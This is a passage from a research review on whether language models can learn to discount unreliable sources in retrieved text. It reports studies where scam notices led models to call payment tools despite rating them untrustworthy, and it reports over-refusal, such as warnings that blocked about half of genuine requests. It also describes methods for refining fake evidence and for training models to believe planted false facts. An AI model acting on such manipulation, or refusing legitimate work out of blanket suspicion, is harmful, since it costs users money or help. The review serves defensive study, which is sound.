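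The source of a claim the model learned in training may also be hard to recover. In their main setup, Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't tell from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias. If the model contains no record of a claim's source, the claim can't easily be discounted when that source turns out to be bad. A passage in the prompt, by contrast, can appear with its source's name.

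A model that can discount a passage in its prompt may still believe the same passage after training on it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on machine-written documents that supported a false claim. Each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the most outlandish claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even when it listed which parts were false. Yet the models easily recognised that such documents were false when asked whether they were trustworthy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags may have worked better because the training data showed what followed from each tag, while the notice only stated that the document was false.

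Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to believe anything that appeared in a special field of the prompt, which is the opposite of discounting. Each training example put a fact, usually a false one, in that field, followed by a document that assumed it was true. On new false facts, the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with a fact but attributed it to the prompt, so the 9% doesn't mean that it was sceptical.

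This is good evidence that fine-tuning can change how much weight a model gives to part of its prompt, and that the change extends to facts it wasn't trained on. It also suggests that, if discounting works the same way, a training set should cover many different false claims rather than many passages about a few. But the special field is a kind of label, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to discount unmarked passages.

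Other researchers have added source information to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn more efficiently when each document follows its web address. The addresses may teach the model which sites are useful, or they may only help it group similar documents regardless of quality. Grouping seems more likely, because topic names written by a language model worked about as well. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models given either web addresses or detailed quality scores needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion, while coarse categories made no noticeable difference. Both papers measure general performance, not discounting, though *The SMeL Test* suggests that more capable models trained this way could learn to discard untrustworthy sources.

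### Putting the track record in the prompt

A model can also learn how reliable a source is from a record of the source's past answers in the prompt. This is closer to RAG, because the model has to read the record and apply it to a new claim. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Epistemic Context Learning*, with other language models as the sources. In the simplest version, the prompt contains five earlier questions with answers from two other models, one always right and one always wrong, followed by a new question with both models' answers. As Zhou and colleagues define it, the record doesn't show which of the earlier answers are correct, so the model has to judge them itself.

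They trained small models with RL that rewarded only a correct final answer. They then changed the test in two ways. In the first, the source with the good record was wrong on the new question and the other source was right. In the second, both were wrong. The table shows the percentage of questions Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly when the sources gave only their answers and when they also gave their reasoning.

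| New question | Maths, answers only | Maths, with reasoning | Code, answers only | Code, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources behave as before | 73.0 | 86.5 | 75.7 | 86.5 |
| Sources trade places | 62.2 | 81.1 | 67.6 | 89.2 |
| Both sources wrong | 5.4 | 48.7 | 12.2 | 32.4 |

A model that relied on the record would do very badly in the second row, because the record there points to the wrong answer. Qwen's scores fell only a little, and one rose, so it was mostly ignoring the record and choosing whichever answer looked better. But the third row shows that it still depended heavily on the sources. The same model could reach 64.9% on the maths questions after RL without sources, but it scored 5.4% when both sources gave wrong answers.

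Zhou and colleagues got better results by separating the two jobs. The model first read only the record and summarized how reliable each source was. It then saw the new question and answers with this summary in place of the record. They also rewarded the model for naming the more reliable source in the first step. When the model saw only the sources' answers, its score rose from 73.0% to 81.1% on maths and from 75.7% to 89.2% on code. With their reasoning included, it reached 100% on both.

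The separation seems to matter as much as the reward. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same reward to a model that saw everything at once, its maths score in the answers-only setting fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had found ways to guess the reliable source from the new answers without using the record.

This is the best evidence that a model can learn to discount an unlabelled source, and it suggests training RAG models to assess each source before they see the new passages. But sources that are always right or always wrong are much easier to judge than websites. Zhou and colleagues also used a set of other models with more ordinary differences in ability, but the gains were smaller and less consistent. On 40 hard science questions with answers only, naming the reliable source first raised GPT-5.2's score from 90.0% to 95.0% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 90.0% to 85.0%, a difference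 of only two questions in each case.

A search system would also need enough past passages from each source to build a record, and that record would have to be relevant to the new claim. For example, a travel blog that has always been right about museum opening hours may still be unreliable about who runs the museum. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) examines relevance by giving fictional informants identical records and varying the kind of claim they make next.

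## Does it hold against realistic misinformation, and what does it cost?

Nobody seems to have tested CAG on misinformation that people wrote to deceive. The closest evidence is in *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which trained two models to refuse requests based on false notices and tested them on real scams and false claims. When the models had to rate each notice's credibility before acting, training cut harmful actions from 78% to 27% in one model and from 87% to 16% in the other. Without the rating, the reductions were smaller, and in the first model they varied widely between training runs. The second model also became less useful, failing 16% of genuine requests when it gave a rating first, up from 2.5%.

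### What realistic misinformation adds

Language models wrote the fake articles in Pan and colleagues' test. Misinformation outside a test can be harder to spot, because it may sound authoritative, consist mostly of true statements or appear in several places at once. Some of it also includes a request, such as to pay a fee.

HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a study by Omar and colleagues of how tone affects whether models accept false health claims. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing such claims. Some of the prompts were real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. The models were especially likely to accept false claims written in authoritative clinical prose, an effect that *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* calls "clinical language shielding". Arguing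 for a claim with a logical fallacy made the models less likely to accept it, for most kinds of fallacy.

Credibility labels are awkward to apply to a discharge note with an error in a single sentence. The label covers the whole passage, and Pan and colleagues' formula would label it high because the note is recent, relevant to the patient and from a good source.

True statements and repetition can mislead models too. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In some tests, the context contained only true facts about the wrong candidate, like accurate passages about Hale's career when the question is who directs the Corran Museum.

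The model was more likely to keep its correct answer about a fact when it also got related facts right. As more agents backed the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on the facts where the model did best on related ones, and from 76% to 60% where it did worst. Xu and colleagues also trained models to give the same answer regardless of context, which made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle. That could backfire in RAG, where the context is often meant to correct the model.

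### Evidence that looks genuine

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, along with fake evidence for them. The evidence started as social media comments that implied the claim was true. GPT-4.1 then criticised each comment's authenticity and rewrote it in response, for up to five rounds. For the claim that a solar eclipse could disrupt phone service, the first comment only expressed surprise at the news. After three rounds, the evidence described a segment on Chile's national television in which local astronomers explained the danger.

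The models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The table shows average ratings for the subtlest third of the claims.

| Model | No evidence | First draft | After three rounds | After three rounds, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |

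The first drafts of the evidence had little effect and made the two GPT models more sceptical. The refined evidence raised belief by an average of 93% across all models and claims. This percentage overstates the change, because the scale starts at 1 and a move from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase, but the effect is still large. GPT-5 rated 95% of the subtle claims at 3 or below without evidence, and only 26% with refined evidence. On 250 examples of real-world misinformation, five rounds of refinement lowered that share from 96% to 54%.

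Qwen-turbo's belief in the false claims was 23% higher with its reasoning mode on than off. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether the evidence is internally consistent than to whether it fits known facts, though this comparison covers only one model.

The models may have been right to change their ratings. If a reader gives the eclipse claim odds of 1 to 9, then reads evidence that is nine times more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false, the odds should rise to even. Human experts who were asked not to look anything up also found 89.5% of a sample of the evidence credible. But the broadcast never happened, and a reader can't tell that from the text alone.

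However, a search system has a record of where it found the text. If a social media comment cites a national broadcaster, a label based on the page's actual origin would still identify it as a social media comment. This may be the best argument for giving models credibility labels.

Wan and colleagues tried a different remedy, in which another model reads the claim and the evidence and writes a warning about the evidence's intent. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings (last column of the table), belief fell by 31.8% on average, but GPT-4.1 had also written the fake evidence, which may have helped. Warnings written by Qwen2.5-72B lowered belief by 11.0%.

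Every claim in this test was false, so a warning that made models doubt everything would have scored just as well. This is a concern because the prompt calls for a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, so honest evidence for true claims would also get one.

The same study contains a hint that fake evidence can change what a model says it believes without changing how it behaves. The researchers had GPT-5 write 800 requests for everyday advice, based on claims that it had rejected at first but accepted after reading the fake evidence. The evidence changed GPT-5's advice in only 29% of these cases.

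### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

Kanaan and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, with models acting on information they said they distrusted. They tested five models on 196 false notices from fictional organisations. Seventy-nine asked for a payment or private details such as a password, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed date or location. Each false notice was paired with a genuine one from the same organisation.

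The model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it to act on the notice, for example by submitting an account number and a one-time code to a web address. The model had simulated tools for submitting forms, sending payments, messaging contacts and adding calendar events. An action counted as harmful if the model called a tool with the details that would cause the loss. The table shows the percentage of false notices that led to a harmful action.

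| Model | No rating | Rating first | Rating first, notices rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 67 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 |

The last column shows how often models acted on notices they had rated untrustworthy, which ranged from 27% to 99% of cases. Still, a higher trust rating made action more likely in four of the five models.

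Acting on a doubtful notice can make sense. If the notice has a 30% chance of being genuine, acting is worthwhile when 0.3 times the gain is more than 0.7 times the loss. A calendar entry might pass that test, but a bank transfer almost never would. Gemini's behaviour fits this reasoning. It refused every request for payments or private details but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, despite giving them an average rating of 1.70. Many of those notices were also impossible to check from the prompt.

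This doesn't excuse the other four models, which, on payments and private details, acted on 34% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. Some of these failures may be less serious than they look, because the scoring doesn't record whether a model warned the user while acting, but a warning does little good after a payment has gone through.

Removing the request for a rating raised harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for payments and private details. A test that asks for a rating first will therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use, where nobody asks for one.

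Real attacks gave similar results. Kanaan and colleagues tested 104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 scam text messages, and the four open models acted on 65% to 99% of those they rated 3 or lower. Gemini acted on 40% of the claims it rated that low, but only 4% of the text messages. Such attacks are a small part of misinformation, since only about 2% of the false claims in the wider archive included a request for the reader to act. Most misinformation would do harm in a RAG system by changing an answer.

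### Why models do as the user asks

In these tests the user explicitly requested the harmful action, so a model might have acted because it was told to. Kanaan and colleagues checked this by having the user forward the notice with the necessary details and ask the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and among notices rated 3 or lower they fell from 67% to 27%. But correct actions on genuine notices fell about as much. The explicit request explains a lot of the harm, but removing it mostly made the models less active in general.

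Making the notices look more suspicious, with spelling mistakes, generic greetings and urgent capitals, had much less effect. It lowered the average rating by about one point out of seven, but the rate of harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

Models' tendency to accept false context comes partly from instruction tuning, the training stage that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows requests. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang et al., 2025) compared four open models before and after this stage. Each model was given questions it could answer correctly on its own, along with a persuasive paragraph supporting a wrong answer, presented as either a user message or an assistant message. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer on questions from Natural Questions.

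| Model | Before tuning, from assistant | Before tuning, from user | After tuning, from assistant | After tuning, from user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.4 | 52.3 | 47.0 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 | 52.7 | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7 | 68.6 | 86.0 | 84.6 |

Before tuning, all four models were more easily misled by the assistant's messages than by the user's. After tuning, the reverse was true for three of them. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B, also became more susceptible to the user than it had been before tuning.

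Han and colleagues also put the paragraph in the same message as the question, which is closer to how RAG systems often present passages. Tuning raised the error rate there too, by 6 to 44 points on these questions. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because each rate covers only the questions that version of the model already knew, and the base models needed an improvised chat format. Still, it suggests that training a model to discount passages has to counteract a tendency that its earlier training strengthened.

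An instruction can offset the habit in some models. Han and colleagues told the models to rely on their own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On the same questions, this reduced error rates in relative terms by about 69% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-4o mini, but the error rates of the four open models barely changed.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Kanaan and colleagues also tried warnings. In the simplest, a 44-word message, they told the model that urgent notices about deadlines, accounts and fees are often fraudulent and that it should check them through an official channel. The table shows the effect of this warning when the model also gave a rating first.

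| Model | Harmful actions, no warning | Harmful actions, warning | Correct genuine actions, no warning | Correct genuine actions, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

The warning stopped three-quarters of Gemini's harmful actions, the best result of any model, but it also stopped almost half of its useful ones, the worst result. The tradeoff was better for Gemma-2-27B, whose harmful actions fell by 20 points and useful actions by 7.

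Longer messages that added an example of misinformation and a rebuttal worked no better than the short warning in this test. Reminding a model of its own rating worked about as well as the short warning on average, and much better on Gemma-2-9B, where it cut harmful actions to 56%. So a reminder can increase how much a model's own judgement affects its actions.

A model can become safer by getting better at telling false notices from genuine ones, or by discounting both more heavily. To distinguish these two effects in the credibility ratings, Kanaan and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen genuine item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If a warning lowers every rating by the same amount, AUC doesn't change because the items stay in the same order.

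Most of the messages mainly increased suspicion. An irrelevant message made Llama-3.1-8B noticeably more sceptical but left its AUC at 0.67. Examples of generated misinformation lowered Gemma-2-27B's ratings of generated items, as intended, but lowered its ratings of genuine items more, so its AUC fell from 0.755 to 0.683. Judged only by the average rating of generated items, the examples would have appeared to work.

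These AUC figures measure how well a model separates two kinds of text, not how well it separates truth from falsehood. The researchers made the synthetic misinformation by asking four language models for misleading stories and keeping those that one of the four, GPT-4o-mini, rated believable and shareable. When people checked 150 of these stories, 114 were true, 28 were unverifiable, 8 were misleading and none was demonstrably false. Anyone who builds training data by asking a model for misinformation should check that the output is false.

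The 196 notices are a better test because they were false by design. All three kinds of warning improved AUC on them in every model, including Qwen3-14B, which still acted on almost everything.

### Training models to refuse false notices

Since better ratings didn't reliably lead to better actions, Kanaan and colleagues trained models directly on how to act, without asking them for credibility ratings. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones, all written by language models. They trained the models to carry out the request in every genuine notice, and to respond to every false one by taking no action and saying that the message showed signs of being false or a scam.

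The researchers trained a control model for just as long on genuine notices alone. They trained each version three times and tested it on the 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests. The table shows the average percentage of the attacks and of the requests that led to action.

| Model and condition | Attacks: untrained | Attacks: control | Attacks: trained | Genuine: untrained | Genuine: control | Genuine: trained |
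|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

The control acted on more attacks than the untrained model because it was trained only on notices that deserved action. It learned how to use the tools correctly, but also that it should always use them. Hahm and colleagues, whom Kanaan and colleagues cite, likewise found that fine-tuning models on harmless tasks can make them more likely to carry out harmful ones. Fine-tuning a RAG model only on questions with reliable passages would be the equivalent mistake.

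The size of the benefit depends heavily on the baseline. When Llama gave a rating first, training reduced its harmful actions by 70 points compared with the control and by 50 points compared with the untrained model. The first figure isolates the effect of including false notices in the training data, but the second is more relevant to someone deciding whether to train a model at all.

Without a rating, Llama's reduction from the untrained level was only 21 points. Even compared with the control, its 95% interval ran from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase, because results varied so much across the three runs. Gemma's reduction was still 50 points. The weaker protection is odd, since the training examples had no rating either. Perhaps a low rating in the conversation makes the learned refusal more likely, but the study doesn't test this.

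The attacks came from real archives rather than from the models that wrote the training notices, so the trained models can't have succeeded just by spotting machine-written text. This improves on most tests of discounting. But training and testing used the same four tools, and the researchers didn't check whether the models got worse at other tasks.

### How much usefulness does it cost?

We can separate judgement from suspicion in these actions with two standard measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of genuine requests the model carries out and *F* the share of attacks. Then

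*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.975) is 1.96. A higher *d*′ means that the model is better at telling attacks from genuine requests. A higher *c* means that it is more reluctant to act on either. The averages above give these values.

| Model and condition | *d*′ untrained | *d*′ trained | *c* untrained | *c* trained |
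|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Llama, no rating | 0.5 | 1.9 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Gemma, rating first | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma, no rating | 0.4 | 2.5 | −1.7 | −1.1 |

Training improved *d*′ in every case, so the models got better at telling which requests were genuine and didn't just become more suspicious. But asking the trained Gemma for a rating made it much more reluctant to act without making it any better at telling them apart. These numbers are rough because, when nearly all genuine requests succeed, two or three more failures can change *d*′ noticeably.

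Whether training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are attacks. With a rating first, training would stop Gemma from acting on about 71 of them, but it would also cause about 1,350 more genuine requests to fail, or 19 for every attack stopped. On Llama, training would stop about 50 attacks and cause about 90 more genuine requests to fail, or roughly 2 for every attack stopped. If half of all requests were attacks, training would clearly be worthwhile for both models.

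The model could wrongly refuse more often than the test shows, because the genuine notices may have been too easy to recognize. In the one training pair the paper prints in full, the false notice says that a university is closing and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by 5 p.m. The genuine notice says that registration is open for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by refusing anything with a threat and a deadline. Real universities set deadlines for financial aid, and such a model would refuse to help students meet them. The test should include genuine notices as urgent as the false ones.

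Adding warnings to the prompt further reduces how often trained models act correctly on genuine requests. With a warning and an example of misinformation in the prompt, the trained Llama and Gemma models acted on only 13% and 7% of attacks, but their correct actions on genuine requests fell to 76% and 72%. Kanaan and colleagues advise against combining training with warnings.

### Immunizing models with labelled falsehoods

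Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose routinely training models on small "doses" of false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction. The idea comes from psychology, where exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument can help people resist it later. The researchers argue that removing particular false claims from the training data isn't enough, because models also learn the style of misinformation, including vague attributions and invented citations.

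The experiments covered four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The training data combined 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. After training, the average score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by only half a point.

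On Mistral-7B, raising the dose from 5% to 10% increased rejections from 79.0% to 83.5%. At 20%, rejections rose by only another 1.5 points, and the knowledge score was 3.2 points below the original model's.

Some of the benefit of training seems to transfer to new subjects, but much of it doesn't. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. The four untrained models rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of false claims overall.

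This test contains no true claims, so a model that rejected every claim would get a perfect rejection score. Training could teach a model to do this, because the ordinary training examples are questions and almost everything that looks like a claim to be judged is false. TruthfulQA is somewhat reassuring because it also requires correct answers, but it doesn't measure how often a model rejects true statements. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the risk of over-refusal and leave it for future work. Over-refusal would be easy to measure with Kanaan and colleagues' design, which pairs every false notice with a genuine one.

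The test also presents the false claim directly to the model rather than placing it in one of several retrieved passages. A model that rejects the bare claim "Hale directs the Corran Museum" might still repeat it after reading it in a well-written article.

In a commentary quoted by HealthExec on Omar and colleagues' study, van der Linden and Kyrychenko suggest fine-tuning a model on false health claims while a system prompt instructs it to produce misinformation. They hope the model will connect the falsehoods with that instruction and be more truthful without it. HealthExec reports no test of this on medical misinformation. *Believe It or Not* gives some reason for caution, because its models came to treat plausible false claims as true after training on documents that openly said they were false. An instruction to produce misinformation may work better than such a notice, but a developer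 would need to show that before training a medical model on false claims.
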